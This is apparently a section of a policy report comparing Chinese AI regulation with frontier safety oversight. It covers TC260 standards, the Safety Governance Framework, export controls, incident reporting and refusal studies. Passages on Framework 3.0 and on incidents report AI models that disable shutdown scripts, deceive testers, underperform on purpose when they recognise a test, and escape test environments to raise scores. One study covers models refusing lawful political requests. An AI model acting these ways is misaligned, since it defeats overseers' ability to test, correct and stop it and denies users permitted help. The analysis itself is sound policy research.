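All 31 concern the model's output, the contents of its training data or the company's conduct, rather than the model's capabilities.

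Only four of the listed risks are political, but they get a disproportionate share of the testing. They make up 13% of the list but 32% of the keywords that the standard assigns to particular risks. The refusal questions have to cover only the first two groups of risks, so a company need not write any about danger to someone's health. Bit Wise is right about the priorities when it calls political censorship the "bottom line" of the draft standard, but most of the listed risks are similar to those that consumer lawyers in Europe deal with.

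The official list also shapes the tools that engineers build. *CHILLGuard* (2026) describes a safety filter for Chinese text that has 31 subcategories under five headings, nearly the same five as the standard's. A filter built this way would presumably have to catch a question about growing a pathogen under a related heading, such as terrorism.

### Other requirements

Article 4 of the Interim Measures makes upholding "core socialist values" a binding duty and bans much the same content as the standard lists in its first group of risks. The table shows the procedure applied to this duty and four other requirements.

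| Requirement | What remains without the political items | What it changes | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Core socialist values" duty | Bans on promoting terrorism, hatred, violence and pornography | What the model says | Political, except for the terrorism ban (dual-use) |
| Training-data filtering | Removal of terrorist, violent, discriminatory and other unlawful material | What the model learns | Dual-use, but weak as written |
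| Refusal training | Refusal of extreme or unlawful requests | What the model says | Dual-use |
| Keyword list | Terrorist, violent and discriminatory terms | What users can ask and what passes the data filter | Political and ordinary consumer protection |
| Supply-chain clause in TC260-003 | The whole clause | The company's access to chips and software | Ordinary consumer protection |

Training-data filtering has the most potential, because it could limit what a model can do. A model that wasn't trained on detailed laboratory methods for making a virus more infectious would probably be less useful to an attacker, even after someone had removed its refusals. But the current filter doesn't cover such material. To make it a safeguard against weapons, TC260 would have to add some technical biology and chemistry to the list of material to remove, and decide how much useful science it was willing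 to exclude.

Refusal training can serve both political content control and catastrophic-risk safety, but it is uncertain how many dangerous requests it would catch. The standard requires a model to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or obviously meant to elicit unlawful content, and to answer all others. A model that meets the standard should refuse a direct request for a bomb recipe, but a gradual series of questions about laboratory technique might not seem extreme enough to trigger a refusal.

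Keyword lists are much better at catching slogans and names than questions about weapons. Someone can ask about growing a pathogen without using a suspicious word, and a list that blocked the names of pathogens would also block medical students' questions. The keyword list is therefore not marked as dual-use, although it must include terms about terrorism.

The supply-chain clause directed companies to focus on whether their supplies would continue, a natural worry for Chinese firms under American export controls. A foreign official might misread it as protection against sabotaged chips. The sentence after it did recommend chips that check their own software when they start up, but neither sentence remains in GB/T 45654-2025. The new standard does require regular code audits and backdoor checks, both of which are dual-use.

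### The sentence on long-term risks

One sentence in TC260-003 names catastrophic risks. It tells providers to pay close attention to the long-term risks of generative AI, to be cautious about AI that may be able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, and self-modify", and to focus on the possible use of generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. This covers most of what frontier safety researchers worry about. TC260 published the document in February 2024, before any of the four frontier laws in the EU and the American states took effect.

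The sentence uses the word "shall", but it requires only attention, caution and focus, so a company could comply just by thinking about the subject. It also appears in chapter 4, among the general provisions, while the security assessment covers only chapters 5 to 8, so a company could report that it had fully met the requirements without mentioning malware or weapons. No keyword, test question or pass mark was based on the sentence. Bit Wise noticed the lack of detail, as did Concordia AI's Kwan Yee Ng in the talk *AI Policy in China*.

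TC260 left the sentence out of the May 2024 draft of the national standard, and the final text, GB/T 45654-2025, did not restore it. The drafters may have decided that a filing standard shouldn't include a subject without a test for it. They probably hadn't lost interest in the subject, since, as Ng points out, the same committee discussed frontier risks at length in its AI Safety Governance Framework that September. But the Framework has no legal force, and companies don't use it to prepare their filings.

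The sentence is the only provision in either document that counts as addressing catastrophic risk, and it created no testable duty. An assessor who cites it as evidence of frontier oversight should add that it is no longer in the standard.

### The case for transfer

Ng argues that regulators could use the algorithm registry and security self-assessments to address frontier risks if they became concerned about them. For instance, they could ask developers to assess whether a model would help someone develop a biological weapon, and to include the results in the filing.

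There is a strong case that China could extend its political content controls to catastrophic risks. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) already tests chatbots before launch, whereas a country starting from nothing would have to pass a law, set up an agency and persuade companies to hand over their models. The CAC can hold back a model over an answer about Taiwan, and it could do the same over an answer about anthrax, perhaps with only a new template and new test questions. Companies already train their models to refuse political requests, and could use the same methods for requests about weapons.

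The transfer would be easier for weapons than for loss of control. Refusal training addresses user requests, but a model may disable its own shutdown script without being asked. Officials may also be less receptive to concerns about loss of control. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of accounts of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Alvin Wang Graylin judges that proposals about loss of control are unlikely to gain traction in China, but sees better prospects for cooperation against people who misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks.

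### Political and safety refusals in the same models

If refusal training serves both purposes, Chinese models should refuse harmful requests as well as political ones. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* with 58 political and 58 non-political requests of similar severity. The political requests sought help with authoritarian abuses, such as rigging an election or persecuting an ethnic group. The non-political requests came from a standard collection of harmful requests, on subjects such as hacking, harassment and chemical or biological harm. The table shows how often each model refused when asked plainly in English.

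| Model | Political abuses | Other harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 96.6% | 100% |
| DeepSeek | 79.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 87.9% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.4% | 100% |
| Four US models together | 64.7% | 94.3% |

The Chinese models refused every non-political request, so political control had evidently not displaced ordinary safety training. But few of the requests can have concerned mass-casualty weapons, and blunt requests are the easiest to refuse. The Chinese models also appeared stricter than the American models on political abuses, but with four models from each country, the difference could easily be chance, and it disappeared when the researchers left out two of the American models.

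Refusing to help rig an election is hardly censorship, so this test provides little evidence about political control in the usual sense. A second experiment by Liu and colleagues tests it more directly. They wrote 216 requests from an "ordinary citizen" who wanted help with lawful, peaceful political activity, and changed only the place names and the government. The Chinese models refused 86% of the requests about China, 24% of those about a foreign democracy and 29% of those about an invented place. Kimi, for example, planned a petition for a Canadian city but referred the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese.

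The American models also refused requests about China more often than requests about other places (23% compared with almost none), but they refused much less often overall.

The Chinese models refused 60% of requests to bring people together for a political cause, compared with 33% of requests to research or write something alone. They refused more than half of the requests to organise people even when the cause was support for the government. They were far less likely to refuse requests to organise a blood drive or a park clean-up. The models have learned something quite specific about Chinese politics, which seems unlikely to help them recognise a dangerous experiment.

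One result does favour transfer. The Chinese models refused 42% of requests that criticised a government but involved no organising. Yet when asked to classify such requests, three of the four correctly labelled 95% of them as involving no organising. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may make their models refuse too much because answering a forbidden question is worse for them than refusing a permitted one. If the CAC cared as much about pathogens as about political content, developers might be just as cautious about them, though the models would be less useful to biologists.

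Other studies have examined whether the two kinds of refusal depend on each other inside the model. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) removed a Qwen model's political refusals while preserving its refusals of harmful requests. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) found that political sensitivity and safety were nearly separate inside models from three laboratories but closely linked in a fourth. Developers may therefore be able to reuse their methods for training political refusals, but training a model to avoid discussing Tiananmen often won't make it refuse requests for help with nerve agents.

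### Where the transfer argument is weak

The people who run a censorship system may have the wrong expertise for judging catastrophic risks. Someone who can spot a coded reference to a banned protest can't necessarily tell whether an answer about virology contains the one step an attacker lacks. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators described safety as security and information control, and Graylin found comparatively little attention to weapons. In this account, Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority.

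Paul Triolo, in the same publication, is more optimistic about the supply of experts. He describes the Shanghai AI Laboratory as perhaps China's most capable evaluator of frontier models, with work that goes well beyond content moderation. But he found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to other companies' models before release, or that its findings automatically affect approval. As far as outsiders can tell, the laboratory's expertise will add little to the filing procedure until the government connects it to the CAC's regulatory power, which could perhaps happen quite quickly.

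Developers subject to content checks may also learn to satisfy the checker. In one model family Frank studied, refusals of politically sensitive questions fell from 25% to zero over three generations, while the answers moved closer to the official account. Counting only refusals would have suggested that censorship had ended. Similarly, when Liu and colleagues asked their questions in Chinese, 23% of the answers to political requests avoided the request without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English. They also found that the models that refused most often were not reliably the hardest to get around.

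Smoothly evading a political question may serve the state better than refusing to answer it. But if a model only looks safe when tested for weapons risks, it is dangerous, because the authorities will stop looking for those risks.

The most serious objection is that censorship leaves a model's abilities in place. When Frank suppressed the political control in four models, three of them Chinese, most of the four gave accurate answers about events they had previously avoided or distorted. The knowledge was still in the models, which had been trained not to express it. Much dangerous knowledge probably also remains in a model trained to refuse.

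Frank's result also raises a doubt about data filtering, because at least two of the Chinese models knew the facts despite the filtering that Chinese rules require. These were small open-weight models, which may not be the versions that companies filed, so this is weak evidence about how carefully companies filter. But if companies can't keep one of the most closely censored subjects in China out of a model, they may find it no easier to keep out scattered facts about microbiology.

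The argument that political content control transfers to catastrophic-risk safety is strong for the CAC's legal and administrative powers, moderate for refusal training, and weak for the tests. If Beijing decided to introduce frontier oversight, it could build on the filing system faster than most countries could build oversight from scratch. But Beijing has not yet made that decision, so an assessor can't give China credit for it.

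### Whether a mixed motive matters

A mixed motive should not count against a rule that works. If the CAC required every developer to show that its model could not help someone make a nerve agent, mainly because an attack would embarrass the Party, the test would protect people just as well as one with a nobler purpose. Laws elsewhere also have mixed aims. The EU's definition of systemic risk covers harm to fundamental rights as well as catastrophe, and few people treat that as a reason to discount the EU's rules on weapons.

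A regulator's motives are still useful evidence when an assessor cannot see whether a rule works. The CAC's known priorities are political, so it is reasonable to guess that most of its unpublished test questions are political too.

Motives also matter when a regulator's aims conflict. Suppose a leading Chinese model helped someone attack a hospital's computers. A safety regulator would want to warn other developers and foreign governments quickly, but one that also has to protect the national image would have a reason to keep the incident quiet. An assessor should therefore examine duties that depend on openness, such as incident reporting, especially closely, and can worry less about motive where outsiders can test the released model themselves.

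Recognising China's rules as safety oversight could also legitimise censorship. Graylin and colleagues report that sceptics fear cooperation with China on safety would have this effect on content rules that the United States opposes. Assessing each requirement separately reduces that risk. A foreign government could recognise China's backdoor checks, and a weapons test if China introduced one, without accepting that a chatbot should refuse to help with a petition in Shanghai.

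## Checking Chinese rules that address catastrophic risk directly

China's filing standard contains no test for weapons knowledge or loss of control. Chinese officials discuss both mainly in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which companies can ignore without penalty. The binding rules that come closest to frontier safety cover cybersecurity incidents and exports, and their drafters also had other aims.

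### Three versions of the Framework

TC260 has published a version of the Framework each September since 2024. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* credits the first with "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks". In that version, TC260 warned that AI could help people without expertise to design or acquire nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also described a future system that acquires resources, copies itself and tries to seize control from humans. Four months earlier, TC260 had removed a sentence on similar long-term risks from its draft filing standard.

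Version 2.0, in 2025, gave knowledge of these weapons a separate entry and made preventing loss of control a guiding principle. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, described the changes differently in an interview with the state broadcaster CCTV, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Wen said the first version concentrated on flaws in the technology and risks from its use, the second added wider effects on jobs and ethics, and the third responds to the spread of agents.

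Both descriptions are fair, because the Framework covers far more than catastrophic risk. Version 3.0 also deals with biased data, inaccurate answers, robots that injure people and users who grow too attached to a machine. In one entry on the supply chain, the Framework accuses "individual countries" of using export controls to cut off chips and software. An assessor should mark this complaint about American trade policy separately from the entries on dangerous models.

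### What version 3.0 covers

In the preface to version 3.0, the national standards committee TC260 covers recent advances in models and agents and the growing threat of cyberattacks. It then discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then speed up the next round. TC260 describes this as a trend that has already appeared and calls for vigilance over whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what people can foresee and control. This is one of the more speculative worries of frontier safety researchers, and it appears on the document's first page, but the preface proposes no limit on research into recursive self-improvement.

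The entry on unexpected behaviour is more concrete. TC260 says that, to complete a task, a model may break rules, take system permissions or outside resources without authorisation, and get around its safeguards. It may also deceive its testers, hide what it can do or refuse instructions. Besides the reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, TC260 cites models that recognised a test and deliberately performed worse to get a more favourable result. It also cites models that escaped from their test environment and broke into real systems to improve their scores.

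TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes a model harder to control, interrupt and test reliably. The testing problem also applies to China's own filing procedure. Officials who test a chatbot at a provincial office assume that it will behave the same way after launch. A model that could detect the test might pass by behaving well only while it lasted, and neither a larger question bank nor a higher pass mark would reveal this.

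The Framework separates two cyberattack hazards. A person with little training can now direct a complex attack in ordinary language, and an agent with a legitimate task may attack a system on its own initiative to finish that task. For example, an agent told to retrieve a file might break into the server that holds it. TC260 says the second kind of attack could cause widespread incidents without warning. California's SB 53 leaves out attacks that a person closely directs, so on this hazard the Framework is closer to the EU's code of practice.

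TC260 mentions "catastrophic risks" in its opening statement of principles, where it calls for active research into shared criteria for responding to them, which is a commitment to study the problem. It also calls for timely action against risks to human survival and development, and for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response that keep AI under human control. These principles describe a system that China would like to have, and a government could adopt all of them without yet requiring anything of developers.

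The Framework is fairly even-handed about open-weight models. Users can weaken or remove their safeguards, and the developer can't repair every copy after discovering a fault. But TC260 also criticises closed models because they are hard for outsiders to audit. According to the interviewer in Huaqiao's longer copy of *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), version 3.0 also names prohibited conduct in downloading and using open-source models. The interviewer called these prohibitions red lines, though the document has no legal force.

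### Whom the Framework binds

The Framework assigns responsibilities to model developers, service providers and users, and its fifth chapter has separate guidelines for research and development, deployment, operation and use. The chapter addresses a gap in the Interim Measures, which mostly leave out research and development. An appendix on managing the risks of agents takes up about nine of the 48 pages in the Chinese text. But none of these guidelines creates a legal duty.

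Wen told CCTV that the Framework was "not mandatory" but could serve as a yardstick when regulators supervise companies. Companies that follow it may also win customers' trust. Both incentives could matter, but the Framework probably has much less practical force than GB/T 45654-2025, because a company can complete a filing without a chapter on whether its model hides its abilities.

Officials have described a more demanding system of checks. In China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft version 3.0, outlines three layers: companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. The tests would be updated as the technology changed. China would do well on independent checking if the CAC required all three layers for dangerous abilities.

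In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, said that China still urgently needed to put in place regular professional testing to find contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safeguards. GB/T 45654-2025 already requires companies to check regularly for backdoors, so Wang's comment suggests that the expertise needed to meet this requirement is still lacking. An assessor should give the comment more weight than a general promise, because an official has little reason to exaggerate the system's weaknesses.

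Geopolitechs observes that the CAC has been in no hurry to issue new binding rules since those on generative AI, and has relied on the Framework's yearly updates instead. This makes it easier to keep up with a fast-moving field. TC260 added the risks of agents within about a year of their becoming widespread, while a legislature might have taken longer. But because the September updates don't require a vote, TC260 could also use one to weaken the Framework.

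It is hard to tell how highly officials prioritize catastrophic risk. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of loss of control but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. By September 2026, Concordia AI was reporting that China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and the use of AI in biology. The same month, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) said policymakers were preparing for some of the risks that researchers at Anthropic had warned about. The later reports may reflect growing concern, or only a difference between a think tank and a regulator.

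### Grading risk and testing for it

Version 3.0 grades risk by where an AI system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. Higher grades are supposed to bring stronger measures. This would be an important change from the public-opinion trigger, because grading by intelligence would make capability count.

The result would depend heavily on how an assessor combined the three. Suppose each gets a score from 1 to 5, and only 50 of a company's own researchers use its most capable model. The model might score 5 for intelligence, 2 for its setting and 1 for scale. Its grade would be about 2.7, in the middle of the range, if the assessor averaged the scores, and 5 if the assessor used the highest one. Using the highest score is clearly better for frontier safety, because having few users does little to reduce the danger from a model that is stolen or escapes control.

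A July 2026 draft standard on risk grading could give companies a common method, but as a draft it is not binding. The filing standard took almost 18 months to go from a draft in May 2024 to entry into force in November 2025. At the same pace, the grading standard would take effect around the end of 2027. By then, companies will be using it to grade models very different from those its drafters could test.

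TC260 also has a working group on AI safety, which can propose and draft standards but can't impose them. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reported that plans for technical standards in early 2025 included frontier risks. Such plans are useful evidence of what the committee sees as its job, but they carry little weight in judging comparability until they lead to a standard that companies must meet or that officials use in deciding on filings.

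The industry ministry has taken another approach with a safety benchmark, a common set of tests for comparing models. A good benchmark could supply the evidence about dangerous abilities that the filing standard doesn't require. To turn it into oversight, the government would have to require developers to run the tests on the strongest models, decide which results were unacceptable and give those results to an authority that can stop a release. A benchmark can lose its value once developers train their models on similar questions.

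According to Concordia AI, the think tank that ranked loss of control fairly low also found that most of the code-writing models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. No Chinese rule requires a company to respond to such findings before its next release.

### Emergencies and incidents

On 22 September 2025, TC260 published AI emergency response guidelines that explain how to classify security incidents, grade their severity and respond. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* calls them a foundation for emergency response but notes that they do not explicitly address frontier risks. They are practice guidelines, which rank below a national standard, so a company would not break the law by ignoring them.

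The binding duty comes from the CAC's measures on reporting national cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025. Companies that run networks or provide services over them must report serious incidents to the CAC's provincial office within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure must report within one hour. A leak of personal information about more than a million people counts as serious. These deadlines are far shorter than the 15 days in California and the 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

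But the measures apply to events that harm networks, information systems, or the data and services on them. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network and shut down its records, the hospital would have to report the attack quickly. The agent's developer might not have to report anything if its own systems were unharmed, and the hospital might not know that an AI system was responsible.

Many of the warning signs in version 3.0 would fall outside the duty because they damage no network. Examples include a model that conceals its abilities during a test, a model that rewrites its shutdown script on an isolated computer, and a chatbot that gives a user the missing step for growing a pathogen. A frontier regulator would want to hear about all three, ideally before anyone was hurt. California's law has a similar weakness, though it covers some cases of deception.

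The reports also go to the government, so other developers may never learn what went wrong. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance suggested in the China National Radio report that industry bodies could pass on incident notices and other lessons to users and security companies. This would help if companies shared their own models' failures as readily as attacks by outsiders. But they have commercial reasons not to share those failures, and Chinese companies may also worry about embarrassing the authorities.

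China has a fast reporting system for cyber incidents but no equivalent for dangerous models. The CAC could extend the existing duty with a small amendment that defines a "serious model incident" to include deception of testers, escape from a test environment and substantial help with a weapon, and applies the same four-hour deadline. It already has the offices and procedures to receive the reports.

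### The Cybersecurity Law and planned legislation

The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026 and is the only one of these instruments that is a law of the National People's Congress. Its new clause on AI commits the state to supporting research, algorithms, training data and computing infrastructure. It also commits the state to improving ethical rules, monitoring and assessing risks, and strengthening safety supervision. The clause places no obligations on companies.

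Concordia AI also concludes that the clause is mainly a policy signal, creates no new binding obligations for developers and doesn't directly address risks such as AI-enabled cyberattacks. The clause has the highest legal rank of the rules on the list, but its practical value lies in the rules the CAC might base on it. Article 1 of the Interim Measures already cites the Cybersecurity Law as part of their basis, and a future regulation on frontier models could cite the new clause on risk assessment.

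The amendment also fits a broader preference for adding AI provisions to existing laws rather than passing a general AI law. Scholars have continued to draft their own versions of a general law, and Concordia AI covered new ones in October 2026. These drafts can influence legislators but have no official status. A foreign reader could easily mistake a translated draft for a bill, because it is set out in numbered articles like one.

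In November 2026 officials announced plans for safety standards and legislation to cover AI from development to deployment. The Interim Measures exclude research and internal use, which is the most serious gap in the current rules. A law that covered development could close this gap by requiring companies to test models for dangerous abilities before their own staff use them widely and to protect the weights from theft.

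The new rules may not address catastrophic risk directly. The Chinese for "safety standards" again contains *anquan*, so officials could extend content control to the training stage and leave weapons out. An announced law can also remain a plan for a long time, as the general AI law that the State Council planned in June 2023 has. When the text of the new rules appears, an assessor should check which hazards it names, whether it covers models without public users, and what happens to a company that finds a dangerous ability.

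### The October 2026 export controls

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The Ministry of Commerce's Announcement No. 48 (2026) lists 23 in AI, five in biomedicine and 12 in solar power. The public could comment on the proposal until 15 November. The same announcement created a temporary but binding duty to register exports of the listed technologies, which took effect immediately.

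The proposed limits on AI are unusually precise. The table combines the conditions listed in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026), a Guangzhou magazine article, with the two cyber technologies Xinhua reported from the ministry's briefing.

| Technology | Proposed rule | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Prohibited | Trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service |
| Large models | Restricted | Trained on "important data" and then offered as a service |
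| Core technology of large models | Restricted | Any one of: at least 10²⁶ training operations; at least 2 trillion parameters; capability among the world's top ten |
| Agents | Restricted | For example, reliable planning over at least 20 steps, or coordination of at least 60 agents at once |
| High-performance agents | Prohibited | Mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work |
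| AI that writes and mutates malicious code | Prohibited | None given |
| AI that helps find software vulnerabilities | Restricted | None given |

Under the draft, a company could not export a prohibited technology and would need a licence to export a restricted one. The rule covers model weights because installing a model on a foreign customer's computers requires handing them over. Xinhua quotes the ministry as saying that the controls would not cover access from abroad through an app, a website or an API, or lightweight versions that run on a user's device.

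The first number in the third row is the same as California's threshold. The other two conditions catch models that it would miss. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter the model uses and each token (a word or part of a word) it learns from. Many recent models have a very large number of parameters but use only a few of them for any one token. A model with 2 trillion parameters that used 50 billion at a time and learned from 30 trillion tokens would need:

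6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

This is less than a tenth of 10²⁶ and slightly below even the EU's threshold, but the model would be restricted in China because of its size. Rong names three Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but Rong places it among the world's ten most capable models, so it meets the third condition.

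China has proposed a type of capability test that none of the four frontier laws uses as its main threshold. It would cover even a small, cheaply trained model if it was good enough. It would also be awkward to apply, because rankings differ between benchmarks and change every few weeks. A model might need an export licence in January but not in March, because foreign competitors had overtaken it, even though it was no less dangerous.

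The controls affect open-weight models much less than one would expect from the thresholds. They don't cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. The ministry also promises automatic licences for AI technology that a company wants to open-source, so the company can export it almost as soon as it applies. Rong therefore expects the open versions of Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro to face no real restriction, while the closed ERNIE 5.0 would not qualify for the exemption.

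### The registration duty

Until the revised catalogue takes effect, exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign party take control of its owner. The ministry can add other situations by notice. The requirement also covers exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October. According to the announcement, exporters must identify themselves and the recipient, and state the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected value of the deal.

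Yuyuan Tantian's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from an outlet linked to the state broadcaster, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered under this procedure and then went ahead with open-source releases and overseas licences. The procedure partly fills the gap that the Interim Measures leave for developers who only publish weights abroad, because the Chinese state can now learn of at least some of these releases before they happen.

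Officials don't appear to get the information they would need to judge whether a release is safe. The main items listed in the announcement don't include a test of whether the model can help with biological weapons, a description of its safeguards, or an assessment of what would happen if someone removed them. The question about the recipient is also hard to answer usefully for an open-weight release, since anyone can download the model. Yuyuan Tantian says the purpose is to learn about export demand in advance and regulate more scientifically.

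The ministry could still use registration as a safety check. It could require developers to submit the results of dangerous-capability tests, much as the CAC requires test questions for a chatbot, and delay a release while experts examined the model. This would be one of the few points at which any government could act before the weights became public and impossible to recall. Neither the announcement nor the ministry's promise of near-instant licences suggests that it plans to add such a review.

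### Safety or technology protection

The ministry gives safety as one of its main reasons. According to Xinhua, a ministry spokesperson warned that AI that generates malicious code could be used against critical infrastructure, defence or government systems, and that "non-state actors" who obtained it might endanger humanity's common security as well as China's. The spokesperson also spoke of keeping AI under human control and working with other countries against proliferation and loss of control. Most foreign specialists in catastrophic risk would agree with this reasoning.

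The ban on exporting malicious-code technology addresses catastrophic risk directly. So does the limit on tools for finding vulnerabilities, which help both defenders and attackers, and the biomedical list includes technology for work on pathogens. An assessor should treat these entries as real but narrow protection against catastrophic risk. They would be more convincing if China placed comparable limits on domestic use of the same technology, since an attack can start in any country.

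The rest of the draft looks more like protection of valuable technology. It also restricts methods for making polysilicon on production lines with a capacity of at least 30,000 tonnes a year, though solar panels aren't expected to cause a catastrophe. Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), which carries the ministry's full answers, reports the spokesperson's promise to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. This makes sense if the aim is to keep a lead over competitors, but a model that can help someone make a virus more infectious remains dangerous after better models have appeared.

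The timing supports the same reading. Rong traces the policy partly to Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China, moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities blocked the sale in April 2026. Rong concludes that the state has begun to put "technological sovereignty" first. Analysts quoted in the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also stress national security and the outflow of core technology. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) links the draft to competition with Washington.

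The treatment of open weights is the clearest evidence. The ministry gives open releases the easiest route and reserves the real obstacles for private deals with foreign buyers. If it mainly feared that a model trained with 10²⁶ operations might help terrorists, it would examine open releases most closely, because publishing a model's weights spreads its abilities more widely than any private sale could, and nobody can reverse it. The ministry's approach is sensible for a country that wants its open models to become popular abroad without losing its companies and unpublished methods.

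One part of this approach, treating APIs more leniently, is reasonable on safety grounds because a developer can monitor the use of an API but not of weights it has handed over. But the same argument would require more caution about open weights rather than less. Diplomacy also plays a part, as the ministry promises easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that, according to Cheung and Wang, 29 countries joined as founders in July 2026. Membership is a poor guide to whether a country can keep a dangerous model secure.

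On balance, the entries on malicious code and vulnerabilities serve safety, while those on the size and rank of models mainly serve technology protection. This mixed motive matters because the model thresholds lead to a decision about a transfer abroad rather than to safety tests. A Chinese company could train a model using far more than 10²⁶ operations and use it throughout China without the export rules applying to it.

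### Relying on researchers

Zhang Linghan, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law who served on the United Nations advisory body on AI, says that oversight of frontier development in practice rests mainly on researchers acting ethically and reporting problems to the government promptly. The documents are consistent with this account. Before a model reaches the public, developers face few binding rules about which dangers to look for or what to do about them.

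Trial measures on ethics review, in force since December 2023, require institutions to review sensitive research, including some work on AI. Outside experts must review certain projects a second time, including highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety or health is at risk and algorithms that can mobilise public opinion. Unlike the Interim Measures, these measures cover laboratory research, but a general-purpose model with dangerous knowledge of biology doesn't clearly fit either category.

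Relying on researchers has some advantages. They are usually the first to notice that a model behaves strangely, and a phone call to an official can be much faster than a formal procedure. Chinese developers also depend on the government's goodwill, so they may report more than the law requires. A conscientious engineer can also recognise a new problem before a standard covers it, which matters because a rule written in 2024 could hardly have specified every behaviour that worries researchers in 2026.

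But the arrangement depends on people whose employers want to release the model. An engineer may disagree with a manager about whether a test result is alarming, and the incident rules don't help unless a network has been harmed. "In good time" also means little without an agreed list of events to report. California's SB 53 at least protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. The greatest difficulty for a foreign assessor is that good conduct and informal calls leave no public record, so the assessor could not tell an excellent system of this kind from a negligent one.

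The table lists each instrument's status in early December 2026 and the criterion for frontier oversight that it meets or could help meet.

| Instrument | Status | Criterion it would meet |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Recommended; no legal force | Hazards covered, including loss of control and cyberattack; stages covered |
| TC260's AI safety working group | Drafts standards; can't impose them | None directly |
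| Emergency-response guidelines, September 2025 | Recommended | Incident reporting, as preparation only |
| Cybersecurity incident-reporting measures | Binding | Incident reporting, but only for harm to networks, data and services |
| AI clause of the Cybersecurity Law | Binding law, but no duty on developers | None until further rules build on it |
| Risk-grading standard, July 2026 | Draft | Hazards covered; models covered |
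| Industry ministry's safety benchmark | Not binding in itself | Evidence demanded of developers, if testing became compulsory |
| Research ethics review measures | Binding, on trial | Stages covered, for some research |
| Registration of technology exports | Binding, temporary | Models covered, including some open-weight releases |
| Export catalogue revision | Draft | Power to stop a release, for transfers abroad only |
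| Standards and legislation from development to deployment | Announced | Stages covered; others depend on the text |

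## Weighing the evidence of enforcement

China's binding AI rules mostly concern public services, online content and networks. Officials enforce them often and in public. They have deleted millions of posts, forced apps out of stores and reprimanded ByteDance, one of the country's leading AI developers. In judging whether this enforcement amounts to frontier safety oversight, the kinds of harm being penalized matter more than the number of penalties.

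### The available penalties

Article 21 of the Interim Measures sets no fine of its own. According to Zhiqing Rican's filing guide, officials first apply the penalties in higher-ranking laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal information. If those laws have no suitable penalty, officials can warn a company, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem. If the company refuses, or the breach is serious, they can suspend the service. The worst cases can lead to police or criminal penalties.

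The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), somewhat more than California's maximum for a single violation. Fines of that size are for failures that have already caused especially serious harm, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions. A company would therefore not owe one merely because it never tested whether its model would help users with weapons.

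A large developer probably fears suspension more than a fine. It could pay 10 million yuan without much trouble, but it would lose users to a competitor if its chatbot were suspended for a month.

The guide also warns against "false filing", which includes submitting untrue documents and failing to report a major change. Officials may treat this as a serious breach. False filing would be the most worrying offence if China ever required tests for dangerous abilities, because a company with an alarming result would be tempted to leave it out. But all the 2025 cases in the guide concern services that skipped the procedure rather than companies that lied during it.

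### What each kind of evidence proves

An assessor could rank the evidence of enforcement like this, from strongest to weakest:

1. A published penalty that names the rule broken. It proves that officials enforce that rule at least occasionally. It is stronger still if it names the company, because outsiders can then check what happened.
2. A removed or suspended service. It proves that someone can take a product off the market, but the reason may be vague and the decision may not be the regulator's. In July 2023 a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT, according to Han Kun. The store told developers that they lacked the licences required in China.
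3. A delayed approval reported by those involved. It can reveal pressure that never appears in an official notice. However, a company may not know why officials are unhappy, or may blame them for a delay of its own making.
4. Campaign totals. They show how busy officials were, but mix serious cases with trivial ones and seldom say which rule each case involved.
5. Official statements of intent. In China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026), an official counts around 20 AI-related regulations since June 2025. This is evidence of rule-making and tells an assessor nothing about compliance.

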